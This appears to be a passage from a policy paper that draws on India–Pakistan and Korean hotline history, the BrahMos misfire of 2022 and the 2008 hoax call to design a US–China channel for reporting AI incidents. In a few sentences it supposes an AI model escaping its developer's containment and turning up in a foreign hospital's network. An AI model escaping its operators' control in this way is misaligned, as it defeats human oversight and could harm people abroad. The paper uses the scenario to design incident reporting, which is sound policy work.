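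Pakistani troops captured another Border Security Force soldier, Purnam Kumar Shaw, on 23 April 2025, the day after the Pahalgam attack. The Wire (2025) reports that Pakistan held him for 21 days and released him on 14 May, when India also handed back a Pakistani border guard. The hotlines had made a quick return possible for Yadav in 2014, but they could not secure one for Shaw. Although the cases differ, since a river had carried Yadav across the border, the timing suggests that the length of Shaw's detention depended on politics.

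### Faults, practice and missed calls

A routine call reveals a fault before anyone needs the line. When North Korea missed a liaison call in June 2022, South Korean officials presumed that heavy rain had damaged the connection. North Korea missed another call in October, again in heavy rain. Asia Economy reports that the west coast military line worked normally that morning, which made a local fault more plausible than a political decision. Officials could make that comparison because both lines had calls at the same hour.

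Regular calls can reveal a fault, but repairing it can take years. A forest fire destroyed the military line on the east coast in November 2010, and the two Koreas did not restore it until August 2018. South Korea had to supply equipment to the North, and first needed an exemption from United Nations sanctions. Export licensing could similarly delay repairs to an AI incident channel that used restricted American hardware, so the two governments should agree on spare parts when they install the channel.

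Regular calls also give staff practice. Singh warns that interpreters who do not understand the subject have often caused misunderstandings about what the sender meant. The risk would be considerable in AI, where the vocabulary is new. For example, Xi Jinping has spoken of "technological loss of control", and American researchers use "loss of control" to mean that operators can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Interpreters who discussed such terms every week would know whether the two sides meant the same thing.

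A schedule also makes an unanswered call noticeable, but only if the other side usually answers. Yang reports that North Korean ships answered 95 percent of the morning radio checks until June 2020. The two sides had also agreed on a daily contact at 4 p.m., apparently by the same radio, but it succeeded less than 14 percent of the time.

With 95 percent of morning calls answered, the South would expect about 18 unanswered ones a year. If misses were independent of one another, two in a row would happen only about once a year, so a second silent morning would deserve attention. With 14 percent of afternoon calls answered, there would be a better than one in five chance of ten silent afternoons in a row even if nothing unusual was happening, so officials could learn very little from one missed afternoon call.

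Even on a reliable schedule, one missed call is ambiguous. On 8 June 2020 the North missed the morning liaison call but answered in the afternoon, which looked like a passing fault. The lasting cut-off began the next day. Asia Economy reports that after a missed call in April 2023, the Unification Ministry checked the line on its own side and found nothing wrong. There could still have been a fault in the North.

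### How long a fault can go unnoticed

Frequent calls shorten the time a broken line goes unnoticed. If a line fails at a random moment and nobody tries to use it until the next scheduled weekly call, the failure remains undetected for an average of 84 hours, half the 168 hours between calls.

Calls at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. leave gaps of 7 and 17 hours. A failure at a random time has a 7 in 24 chance of falling in the daytime gap, where the average wait until the next call is 3.5 hours, and a 17 in 24 chance of falling in the overnight gap, where it is 8.5 hours. The overall average wait is (7 × 3.5 + 17 × 8.5) ÷ 24, or about 7 hours. Hourly tests would reduce it to half an hour.

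The last column of the table gives the average wait if staff ignore one missed call and act only on the second.

| Schedule | Average wait | Longest wait | Average wait for a second missed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly (DGMO line) | 84 hours | 168 hours | 252 hours |
| Weekdays at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. (liaison line) | 16 hours | 64 hours | 28 hours |
| Once a day (UN Command line, ship radio) | 12 hours | 24 hours | 36 hours |
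| Every day at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. (Korean military lines) | 7 hours | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| Hourly (hypothetical) | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |

The liaison line did worse than a single daily test because no calls were made on weekends. The 64 hours between Friday's closing call and Monday's opening call account for about 12 hours of its 16-hour average. An AI incident channel staffed only in office hours would have the same gap, even though AI models run all weekend.

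The figures overstate the danger on the DGMO line, which officers staff day and night and can try at any time. They also leave out automatic monitoring, which could detect a broken connection within seconds. But automatic monitoring cannot show whether anyone is awake to read a message or knows whom to call next. An AI incident channel would need automatic tests every few minutes and human calls every day. Some of those calls should come at unannounced hours, because a call at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday is weak evidence of who will answer at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

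### Why the denser routine did not save the Korean lines

The Korean armies scheduled fourteen calls a week on their military lines, while the DGMO offices scheduled one. Yet Moon and Boo count seven shutdowns of the Korean lines between 1971 and 2020, lasting about 12 years in all. The DGMO line has no comparable record of shutdowns, most likely because the Indian and Pakistani armies both wanted to keep it.

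The Korean routine did survive a milder dispute. Yang reports in *Ministry of National Defense* that the twice-daily calls were continuing in February 2020, although contact between the two governments had been suspended. Low-level staff could carry on because nobody had told them to stop, until somebody in Pyongyang did so four months later.

Practical use did not protect the lines from such an order. The Korean armies used theirs to exchange information about foreign boats fishing illegally and to support family reunions and railway work. In 2023 the South Korean government appealed on humanitarian grounds for the North to restore contact, citing ships in distress and accidents at sea, according to Asia Economy's *Government*. In Sethi's terms, routine calls build technical and procedural resilience. Political resilience, however, depends on whether each government thinks it would lose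 something by cutting the line.

### The maritime talks as a model for AI

Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings to build a routine for AI. In their AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, the two governments would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Representatives appointed by the governments would lead a coordinating group, and subgroups below it would bring together technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The two sides would introduce this structure in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

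The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defence ministers signed in Beijing in January 1998.

The full text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), provides for three kinds of meeting:

- Annual meetings of two or three days, which the countries host in turn. An admiral or general leads each delegation, and both sides must agree on the agenda.
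- Working groups of specialists, who study agreed topics and report to the annual meeting.
- Special meetings on particular concerns, if both sides want one.

The discussions stay confidential, though the two sides may release an agreed summary. Either government can leave on three months' notice. The agreement creates no telephone line and no duty to report an accident. If Washington and Beijing copied it, they would have a forum for writing the rules of an AI incident channel but would still have to create the channel.

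The meetings have also been less regular than the agreement requires. The "annual" meeting of April 2002 was only the third, according to the US government's Office of International Information Programs (2002), more than four years after the signing. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) describes a virtual session in December 2021, and VOV World reports that the talks then stopped until a two-day meeting in Honolulu. In between, China cancelled several military dialogues over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A government can suspend the talks by not attending, so nobody needed the three-month exit clause.

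The talks later resumed, however. At the November 2025 session in Hawaii, the two militaries reviewed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to Newsgd's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). This suggests that a narrow technical dialogue can resume after a political break, which is a more modest claim than Godek and Elmgren's. The review of past encounters is also worth copying. AI specialists could go through a few closed cases each year and ask what each side knew and when, and whether a warning would have helped.

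### What an AI channel could carry between incidents

The best precedent for routine traffic is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow established in 1987. Khan's *Pakistan and India* (2002) explains that their staff mainly exchanged notifications required by treaties. In January 1991 they also sent voluntary "goodwill" messages about the Salyut 7 space station, which was falling back to Earth. Later that year, when a major fire broke out in the US embassy in Moscow, they used the same link for emergency communications. The link was not designed for fires, but it had trained staff at both ends.

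Drills would be the easiest use of an AI incident channel to agree on. One desk would send a mock notification, and the other would acknowledge it, find the right engineer and reach an official with authority to act. Both would record how long each step took. Drill messages would need an unmistakable label so that nobody took a drill for a real attack or dismissed a real warning as a drill.

Agreeing on shared definitions would take almost as little effort. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, suggests starting from the three categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Elmgren and Koh point to existing templates for notifications, including the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and corporate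 documents in *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) and found substantial common ground. These documents show what each country is willing to say in public, though, and its officials may share less than that with a rival.

The desks would have something real to discuss if they shared minor incidents, such as an AI agent that sent unwanted traffic to servers in the other country without doing damage. There could be few reports at first. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that incident reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, and an agency cannot pass on what companies have not told it.

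Testing methods are more sensitive. According to a summary of her views in AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours reciprocal exchange on incident reporting, model evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She adds that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". American officials might worry that a detailed test for dangerous hacking skills would also show a rival what to train for. The two sides could exchange procedures and scoring rules but keep their test questions private.

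Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, share information in three categories: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. NIST, the US standards agency, has published these categories. Rival governments would have a different objection to sharing each one. A vulnerability report is a set of instructions for an attack until the developer fixes the flaw, so both sides would probably wait for the fix before sending it. A threat report could expose an intelligence source. Neither government is likely to share details of an unreleased model's capabilities, because they would reveal how far ahead its developer was.

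The two governments may also disagree about how often to use the line. RSIS (2012), a Singapore research institute, observed that some states reserve hotlines for high-level crises. Singh wants hotlines tested regularly but used sparingly for substantive business, so that officials keep taking calls seriously. An AI incident channel could satisfy both aims if the desks marked every message as routine or urgent and sent routine ones at fixed times. The rules would have to put that schedule in writing, because an official who expected a call every morning could be alarmed by a silence that the other side considered normal.

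## The duty to report an accident and the BrahMos launch of 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile it developed with Russia, and the missile crashed in Pakistan. India took two days to admit the launch, even though the Indian and Pakistani DGMO offices had probably tested their line the day before the accident, when their weekly Tuesday call was due.

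Several accounts call the BrahMos launch the first time a nuclear-armed state accidentally fired a missile into another. Matt Korda makes the same claim in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), but adds in a note that a Soviet missile apparently went far off course and landed in China in September 1986.

### From launch to admission

Pakistani radar picked up the missile at 6:43:43 pm Pakistani time on 9 March, near Sirsa in Haryana, 104 kilometres inside India. Korda reconstructed the rest of the flight from Pakistani military statements. The missile flew south-west for 70 to 80 kilometres, turned north-west and crossed the border at 6:46:45. It hit the ground near Mian Channu, a small city in Pakistan's Punjab province, at 6:50:29.

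These times put the missile in Pakistani airspace for 3 minutes and 44 seconds (224 seconds), the figure the Pakistan Air Force gave in the press conference that Dawn reported. Korda's text gives 3 minutes and 46 seconds, and VOA gives 204 seconds.

The reported distances vary more. The Pakistani military said the missile flew 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, VOA reported nearly 80 miles (about 128 kilometres), and Korda puts the crash site slightly more than 100 kilometres from the border. Kadidal and Gairola (2022) give about 200 kilometres for the whole flight. That looks too low, because at the speed Pakistan reported, Mach 2.5 to 3, the missile would have covered at least 130 kilometres in the three minutes before it reached the border, in addition to the more than 100 kilometres it flew inside Pakistan.

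The launch site is also in dispute. Indian officials said the missile was launched near Ambala, almost 175 kilometres from where Pakistani radar first detected it. Korda thinks Ambala is more likely than Sirsa, since India has a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. The missile would have needed three to four minutes to cover that distance, so India probably launched it at about 6:40 pm and had ten minutes at most to warn Pakistan before it landed.

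The missile flew at 40,000 feet through airspace where airliners were cruising between 35,000 and 42,000 feet. It damaged property but killed nobody. The first local reports described a crashed private plane whose only occupant had survived, according to The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* (2022). Pakistan's air defence centre then grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours. It reportedly also put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 1 pm on 14 March.

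India said nothing in public on 10 March. A US congressional staffer told The Caravan that officials at the Indian embassy in Washington dismissed Pakistan's account as a fabrication. Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, held his press conference late that evening. Business Recorder's *India has to explain Mian Channu incident* (2022) is time-stamped 10:34 pm, so he spoke between 24 and 28 hours after the crash. He said the object was "most probably a missile" and certainly unarmed, and left it to India to explain. Around midnight, Pakistan's Foreign Office summoned the senior Indian diplomat in Islamabad to protest.

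India's Defence Ministry confirmed the launch on 11 March in a three-line statement. The ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, expressed regret and announced an inquiry. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) puts the delay at 48 hours. Pakistan's national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, said it was two and a half days, but that is too long because he was also speaking on 11 March.

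### Did India tell Pakistan privately?

In ThePrint's *Missile accidentally fired 'during inspection' at secret IAF base, Pakistan 'didn't track'*, unnamed Indian defence sources said India had informed the relevant Pakistani authorities long before Iftikhar's press conference. They would not say when, or at what level. A former Indian fighter pilot quoted in The Wire's *India Needs to Come Clean on Accidental Firing of Missile* also believed that India had passed the news over the DGMO line.

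Yusuf flatly denied it, and Dawn reports that the two DGMOs had not discussed the missile. In Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), other unnamed sources, at least some of them in India, also said the army hotline had not been used to discuss the missile. They said air force officials had instead been shutting down the missile systems to prevent further launches.

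The denial is more convincing. India's statement of 11 March did not mention an earlier warning, although doing so would have answered Pakistan's main complaint. An embassy that knew of a warning is also unlikely to have called the incident a fabrication. An intelligence officer or diplomat may still have passed on something informally, but nobody has publicly given a name or a time.

### How close Pakistan came to firing back

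Bloomberg's sources said Pakistan had prepared to launch a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was amiss. In *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Christopher Clary cites media accounts that Pakistan considered retaliating until it found no meaningful damage at the crash site.

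Neither government has confirmed this. The high alert fits the claim but does not prove it, because an air force would probably raise its readiness after any unexplained missile. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because the 2021 ceasefire was holding and the missile carried no warhead and hit nothing important. Michael Kugelman of the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that both sides had handled the incident well.

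India's silence therefore did not lead to a clash, so nobody can show that a phone call would have prevented one. A call might have shortened the closure of Pakistan's airspace and the five-day alert. It would matter more today, because Pakistani officers who saw another BrahMos coming would remember a recent attack. In May 2025 India fired the missiles at Pakistan on purpose for the first time, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*.

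### Two years of changing explanations

India's account of the cause kept changing. The Defence Ministry first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. On 15 March the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that the launch had happened during "routine maintenance and inspection", and a day later a large Indian newspaper described a simulation exercise gone wrong. On 23 August the air force announced that officers had departed from standard procedure and that the government had dismissed three of them (Kadidal 2022, *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*). Korda notes that India had a commercial reason to blame human error rather than a technical fault. Six weeks before the accident, it had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million.

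One of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, took the government to the Delhi High Court in *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2023). NDTV reports that he had been the unit's engineering officer and said he had followed procedure completely. The government's lawyer replied that the launch had embarrassed India internationally and "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

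The air force told the court on 29 March 2024 that the missile launched because its combat connectors had stayed plugged into a junction box, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024). The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, a Pakistani opinion article, lists further findings from the same filing, including that the operations team ignored warnings and failed to stop the launch. Sharma was still contesting this in October 2024, when he called the air force's reply misleading (The Week, *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan*, 2024).

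### Four agreements and a stray cruise missile

Indian officials had four sets of rules to consult on the evening of 9 March:

- the 1991 airspace agreement, in full the two governments' *Agreement Between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations*
- the 2004 decision to create the foreign secretaries' line, in the two governments' *Joint Statement of India-Pakistan Expert-Level Talks on Nuclear CBMs* (2004)
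- the 2005 missile-test agreement, the two governments' *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*
- the 2007 nuclear-accidents agreement, the two governments' *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*

| | Events covered | Deadline | Route | Stray, unarmed cruise missile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Inadvertent airspace violations; urgent flight safety | "Without delay" once there are results to report; "promptly" for flight safety | Diplomats, to the other air force's headquarters; the army headquarters' telephone line for flight safety | Probably, though most of the text concerns aircraft |
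| 2004 | Misunderstandings and nuclear risks | None | Foreign secretaries' hotline | Officials could have used the line but had no duty to |
| 2005 | Planned tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least three days before a five-day launch window | Foreign offices and high commissions | No |
| 2007 | Accidents relating to nuclear weapons | Immediately | Foreign secretaries' or DGMO hotline, or another agreed link | Probably not |

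The 1991 agreement is the closest fit. Under Article 1, a country that inadvertently violates the other's airspace must investigate promptly and inform the other air force's headquarters of the results. Clary concludes that India's delay appears to have broken this promise, and the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, says that it did. India could reply that the agreement was written for aircraft, not missiles, since other articles set distances for military aircraft and conditions for their flights. Article 1 also requires the results of an investigation, which India did not yet have.

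The case against India is stronger under Article 5, which requires each side to notify the other promptly of urgent flight-safety matters over the telephone line between the two army headquarters (the DGMO line). A missile at airliners' cruising height was plainly a matter of flight safety, whatever the drafters meant by an airspace violation. Clary's criticism relies on Article 1, but Article 5 provided a faster route and did not require officials to wait for an investigation.

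The foreign secretaries' line was a weaker option because it may not have been usable. Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005) reported that in August 2005, more than a year after agreeing to create the line, the two governments were still promising to set it up by September. Clary wrote in 2022 as if a dedicated nuclear hotline were still only a proposal. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) treats the line as existing but says nobody has used it in a crisis. It calls the Indian foreign secretary's failure to phone on 9 March a missed opportunity.

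Kimball compares India's 48-hour delay with the three days' notice required by the 2005 agreement, but that agreement did not apply. It covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles, which follow a predictable path once their engines burn out. The BrahMos is a cruise missile, which flies under power all the way, and it was launched by accident, so India could not have given advance notice.

The 2007 agreement requires immediate notification of an accident that could spread radioactive fallout or create a risk of nuclear war. An unexplained missile from a nuclear-armed neighbour might well create such a risk. But the duty applies only to accidents "relating to nuclear weapons", and India describes the BrahMos as a conventional missile. Kimball reports that an unnamed Pakistani official told Reuters the missile was nuclear-capable, while Korda found no public evidence that it could carry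 a nuclear warhead.

The 2007 agreement may not have been in force at the time of the launch. It runs for five-year terms, and the High Commission of India in Islamabad, announcing an extension, said that one term ended on 20 February 2017. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the new term as 2017 to 2022. Unless the governments renewed it again, the agreement lapsed about two and a half weeks before the launch. The Stimson Center still counted it among the two countries' nuclear agreements in 2024.

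### The helicopter of October 2011

India and Pakistan had resolved an earlier incident much faster, when an Indian army helicopter strayed across the Line of Control in 2011. A Pakistani fighter intercepted it about 20 kilometres inside Pakistani-held territory and forced it to land near Skardu at about 1 pm on 23 October. Pakistani sources told Dawn that they informed India immediately. After India told Pakistan's DGMO that the crossing was a mistake, the helicopter and its four crew left at about 5:30 pm.

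Pakistan released the helicopter's crew, who blamed bad weather, before it had a full explanation. Five months later, India's defence minister told parliament that the main cause was a navigational error and that someone had erased the helicopter's GPS data, according to Lok Sabha's *Army Helicopter Across LoC* (2012). If Pakistan had first insisted on an explanation for the missing data, it might have held the crew for months.

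The comparison makes the DGMO line look slightly more effective than it was. Pakistan had the crew in custody and could question them, and India wanted them back. Relations were also improving, and a Pakistani official said his government had given the crew the benefit of the doubt to protect the peace talks. In 2022 there was no crew to return, and Pakistan had the wreckage, which its engineers could study to learn about Indian missile technology.

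In 2011, Pakistan told India that the helicopter had entered Pakistani airspace. In 2022, Pakistan saw the missile in flight and had the debris within hours, but apparently did not phone India to ask about it.

### Where the notification broke down

A notification takes five steps. Someone has to detect the event, recognise it as reportable, authorise a message and send it, and someone at the other end has to receive it.

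| Step | Helicopter, 2011 (Pakistan tells India) | BrahMos, 2022 (India should have told Pakistan) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Worked | India knew of the launch at once; when it knew of the landing is unclear |
| Recognise as reportable | Worked | Unknown |
| Authorise | Worked | Unknown |
| Send | Worked | Almost certainly failed |
| Receive | Worked | Not tested |

It is unclear how soon India knew where the missile had gone. The air force knew a missile had launched, because it moved to stop others from following. But Rajnath Singh told parliament that India "later learnt" it had landed in Pakistan, and the United States Institute of Peace suggests that India may not have tracked its path at all. ThePrint's sources, however, said the missile followed the route it would have taken in a war. If so, anyone who could read the route loaded into it knew within minutes roughly where it was heading.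 Iftikhar's press conference removed any remaining doubt, but India still waited until the next day to acknowledge the launch.

Nobody outside the Indian government can tell whether officials failed to recognise the event as reportable or failed to authorise a message. The officers may not have known that any rule applied. They may have asked for permission and been left waiting, or a minister may have decided to stay silent. Clary suggests India may have hoped that Pakistan would not notice the missile or find the debris.

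The organisation of the Indian forces may have added to the delay. The missile belonged to the air force, but the hotline runs between the two armies. To arrive before the missile, a warning would have had to pass from the launch unit up through the air force and across to the army within about ten minutes. An American AI developer whose model escaped would similarly have to alert a government agency, which would then have to reach whoever held the line to Beijing.

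### Defining an AI incident by its effect

The India–Pakistan rules covered aircraft, ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons, but not cruise missiles like the BrahMos that went astray. An AI agreement that covered only "frontier models", or systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, could fail in the same way if a smaller model caused the damage.

A definition based on effects would cover any event in which an AI system under one country's jurisdiction or control has caused, or could soon cause, serious harm in the other. Officials could also report an event without first classifying the system involved. A separate article from the Stimson Center (2024) argues that India resists notification rules for cruise missiles because they would put these missiles on a par with nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. Under an effects rule, an Indian officer could have reported the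 BrahMos launch without conceding anything about what the missile was built to carry. An American official could likewise report an AI accident without deciding whether the model counted as "super intelligence".

A broad duty to report AI accidents could produce too many reports. Software crosses borders constantly, while missiles seldom do so by accident, and the duty could cover every faulty chatbot with foreign users. The duty in the 2007 agreement was meant to cover only accidents with radiological significance or a "security implication" for the other country, but the agreement left that phrase undefined. Concrete thresholds would work better, such as any death, or the loss of a hospital's or power company's systems for more than an hour. These would still exclude near-accidents that harmed nobody abroad, but the two sides could discuss those in their routine exchanges.

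A list of covered systems is also easier to negotiate, because each government knows in advance what it must disclose. A Pakistani embassy official told Arms Control Today in 2005 that the missile-test agreement was narrow because both sides had reservations, and that they hoped to gradually agree to more. More than sixteen years later, the agreement still did not cover cruise missiles. Washington and Beijing may have to accept a list to get any agreement, but they should add a general clause for events that meet the harm threshold and involve a system nobody thought to list.

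### When the clock should start

Article 1 of the 1991 agreement requires a country to investigate an incident before it informs the other side of the results. The Indian Air Force gave its account of the connectors to a court in Delhi 751 days after the launch.

The deadline should therefore run from when the responsible side becomes aware of the accident. At 6:45 pm on 9 March, India could usefully have told Rawalpindi that it had launched an unarmed missile by accident, that the missile might enter Pakistani airspace, and that no other launch was under way. It could have said all this without explaining the accident. India's government later abandoned its first public explanation, given two days after the launch, so it is better to leave the cause out of a first message.

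Reporting earlier will produce more false alarms. Suppose a technical desk sees fifty suspicious events a year, of which two prove serious. If it reports all fifty on first suspicion, the other side receives 24 false alarms for each real one and will soon stop waking anyone up for them. If it waits until it is certain, both real warnings arrive late. False alarms can also do harm, for instance if a hospital disconnects its networks because of a mistaken warning.

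The desks could reduce this problem by marking a first message as unconfirmed and separating what they know from what they suspect. They would then have to confirm or withdraw the message within a few hours. They could also require less evidence before reporting fast-moving events. A government should send a doubtful warning when the harm it might prevent, multiplied by the chance that the event is real, exceeds the harm a false alarm would do. If a warning could prevent a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm would do, even a 2 percent chance that the event is real justifies sending it.

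"Awareness" also needs a definition, or a government could put off becoming aware by not asking questions. Singh said "later learnt" without giving a time, and Pakistan had no way of checking when India found out. For AI, the reporting period could start when a developer's staff have reasonable grounds to think the threshold has been met. That only works if each country also requires its companies to tell the government at once.

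### Authority for the duty officer

The BrahMos flight probably took about ten minutes. According to Scientific American, an Indian missile would take five to ten minutes to reach Pakistan's capital or its nuclear command posts. No ministry can draft and clear a statement that fast, so the duty officer's standing permission should come with fixed wording and a short list of the events it covers.

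Governments may fear that such a message would admit liability. A junior official's first words could be quoted in a claim for compensation, and a company's lawyers would worry about lawsuits at home. The agreement could state that a notification admits neither fault nor legal responsibility. It could also borrow Article 5 of the 2007 agreement, which forbids either country from sharing what it learns with a third country without consent, except where the environment, public health or safety is at stake.

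These clauses would limit the legal risk, but not the political one. Pakistan used the accident to question India's competence and said it would take the details to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. India's silence prevented none of this and gave Pakistan a second complaint. Silence would have helped India only if Pakistan had not noticed the missile, which was supersonic and landed beside a Pakistani town. A leak inside a company's computer systems is easier to hide, so the temptation to say nothing will be stronger with AI.

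Fear of punishment may also delay a report. India dismissed three officers over the launch. They were punished for the accident rather than for reporting it, but an officer who expects to lose his job may spend the first hour working out who was to blame. Governments could promise not to punish anyone for a prompt and honest notification, while keeping the right to punish the conduct that caused the accident.

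One risk of advance permission is that an officer could take responsibility for something his country did not do. For example, a stolen American model run by criminals in a third country might at first look as if it had escaped from its developer. The standard form should therefore let him report that a system of American origin may be involved without saying who is operating it.

### Letting the affected side ask first

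The country harmed by an accident will often detect it before the country where the system was built. Pakistani radar operators tracked the missile while Indian officials may not have known where it was. In an AI incident, a Chinese hospital could find a model in its network while the American developer still believed it was contained.

The 2007 agreement already provides for this, since its hotlines are for requesting urgent information as well as sending it. Pakistan could have phoned at 7 pm and asked whether India had launched anything. India would have had to confirm it, deny it or decline to answer, and Pakistan would have learned something from any of these responses. Iftikhar said the onus was on India to explain. That was fair, but it also meant that strike aircraft stood on alert for a day before Pakistan formally asked.

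A drawback of asking questions is that they reveal what the asking side can and cannot see. When Pakistan published the missile's flight path, Indian sources told ThePrint that the errors in it proved Pakistan could not track such a missile. A government might also ask about a suspected AI model to learn whether it exists. The agreement could require the asking side to describe actual damage, and let the other side answer only whether a system under its control is, is not, or may be involved.

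The right to ask could also weaken the duty to report, because a government that expects a question may wait for it. The rules would have to require a report whether or not the other side has asked. The helicopter case worked because Pakistan spoke first and India answered the same afternoon.

### Why the definition should come before the first accident

After the BrahMos launch, analysts called for the 2005 agreement to cover cruise missiles. Clary supported the idea but thought the change probably would not have prevented the accident. It would not have produced a warning either, because the launch was not a planned test. Similarly, an agreement to announce new AI models before release would not oblige anyone to report a model's escape.

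Even this modest reform did not happen. The Stimson Center's article on the aftermath gives two main reasons. The accident never grew into a crisis that hurt both sides enough to make them act, and India preferred to correct its own procedures. A new agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism, which the Indian government, having kept its dealings with Pakistan to a minimum since 2019, would not accept. If Washington and Beijing wait until after a serious accident to define an incident, the country responsible will have the same reason to refuse a definition.

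## Whether the other side believes the message

A notification can arrive on time and still have no effect if the receiving government doesn't believe it. A government that had launched a deliberate attack would also want to call it an accident, so the receiving government can't tell from the message alone whether it was one. It also has to be sure that the other government sent the message. India and Pakistan have had both problems. In the crisis of 1986–87, they stopped using a working hotline because neither trusted what the other might say on it. In 2008, Pakistan prepared for war over a threat that India had not made.

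### Brasstacks, 1986–87

Brasstacks was India's largest military exercise up to that time, and Pakistan feared it was cover for an invasion. *Crisis Communications* (Akhtar, Cervasio and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pakistan tried to find out. Its prime minister, Muhammad Junejo, raised the exercise with India's Rajiv Gandhi at a regional summit in November 1986. Gandhi told him it was only an exercise and promised to scale it back, but India did not do so. Pakistani officials then asked for reassurance over the DGMO line, the two countries' only hotline, and did not get it.

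Pakistan responded by moving forces to where they could strike Indian Punjab. India was fighting a Sikh insurgency there and believed that Pakistan was supporting it. As the two armies came closer to fighting, both sides stopped using the hotline because each feared that the other would use it to hide its real plans. According to Singh's history of the hotline, nobody used it in this crisis, but Pakistan's early enquiry suggests that it first failed to produce a useful answer and then went unused.

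Akhtar and colleagues cite no document showing that fear of deception caused the silence, and an order from either capital could have had the same effect. But their explanation fits Gandhi's earlier broken promise, which would have given Pakistan little reason to believe another assurance from an Indian general. Sending some of the troops home would have been more convincing, because Pakistan could have seen them leave.

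### The hoax call of November 2008

On the night of 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still holding out in Mumbai, a hoax caller telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened an Indian attack. Accounts differ on whom he pretended to be. Sethi describes a call from India's prime minister to Pakistan's, citing *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* by Moeed Yusuf, who later became Pakistan's national security adviser. But that book says the caller posed as India's foreign minister, and *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) says Zardari took the call. Reports from the time agree with Yusuf on both points, so Sethi almost certainly made a mistake.

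Dawn broke the story a week later. It reported that senior members of Zardari's staff had put the caller through without the usual checks because of the tension over Mumbai. They should have written down the number and the message, consulted the foreign ministry, involved the high commission and then called back. The caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory words and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved at once against the people behind the attacks. Over the next day Pakistani fighters flew patrols with live ammunition, and a security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

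Pakistan's government could have checked the message most quickly by calling its own foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, who was visiting New Delhi. He had spoken by phone that evening with India's real foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and later confirmed that the conversation had been cordial. A call to Qureshi that night would have raised doubts within minutes. Instead, the government sent a plane to bring him home and appealed to Washington.

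US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice could not reach Mukherjee at first and wondered whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. When she got through, he denied making the call and asked whether he would be in Calcutta, where he was at the time, if he were preparing for war. *The Unfinished Crisis* (Nayak and Krepon, 2012) takes the exchange from Rice's memoir.

A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that Pakistani investigators had identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh. He was in jail in Hyderabad, Pakistan, over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, and had a secret mobile phone. He had first called Mukherjee's office posing as Zardari, but the staff began checking and told him the minister would get back to him. American operators also screened out suspicious calls to Rice and the White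 House, probably from the same man. Only the Pakistani offices put him through. The investigators said these included the army chief's office, though the army's spokesman found that unbelievable.

Sheikh's call to New Delhi may explain the most convincing false evidence. Pakistan's information minister insisted that the threat had come from the Indian foreign ministry, according to The Washington Times (2008), and officials in Islamabad pointed to a Delhi number on the caller ID. Investigators later concluded that the Indian ministry had called to check on the man claiming to be Zardari. If so, this check made Pakistan more certain that the threat was real. Indian officials had hinted that someone had manipulated the caller ID, which would be a simpler explanation.

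India then struggled to make Pakistan believe its denial. In *WikiLeaks and me* (Dawn, 2011), the Indian television interviewer Karan Thapar recalls that India's high commissioner in Islamabad asked him to ring Zardari, whom Thapar knew, and assure him that Mukherjee had not called. Zardari replied that the call was not a hoax, because his staff had noted the number, but that the matter was closed.

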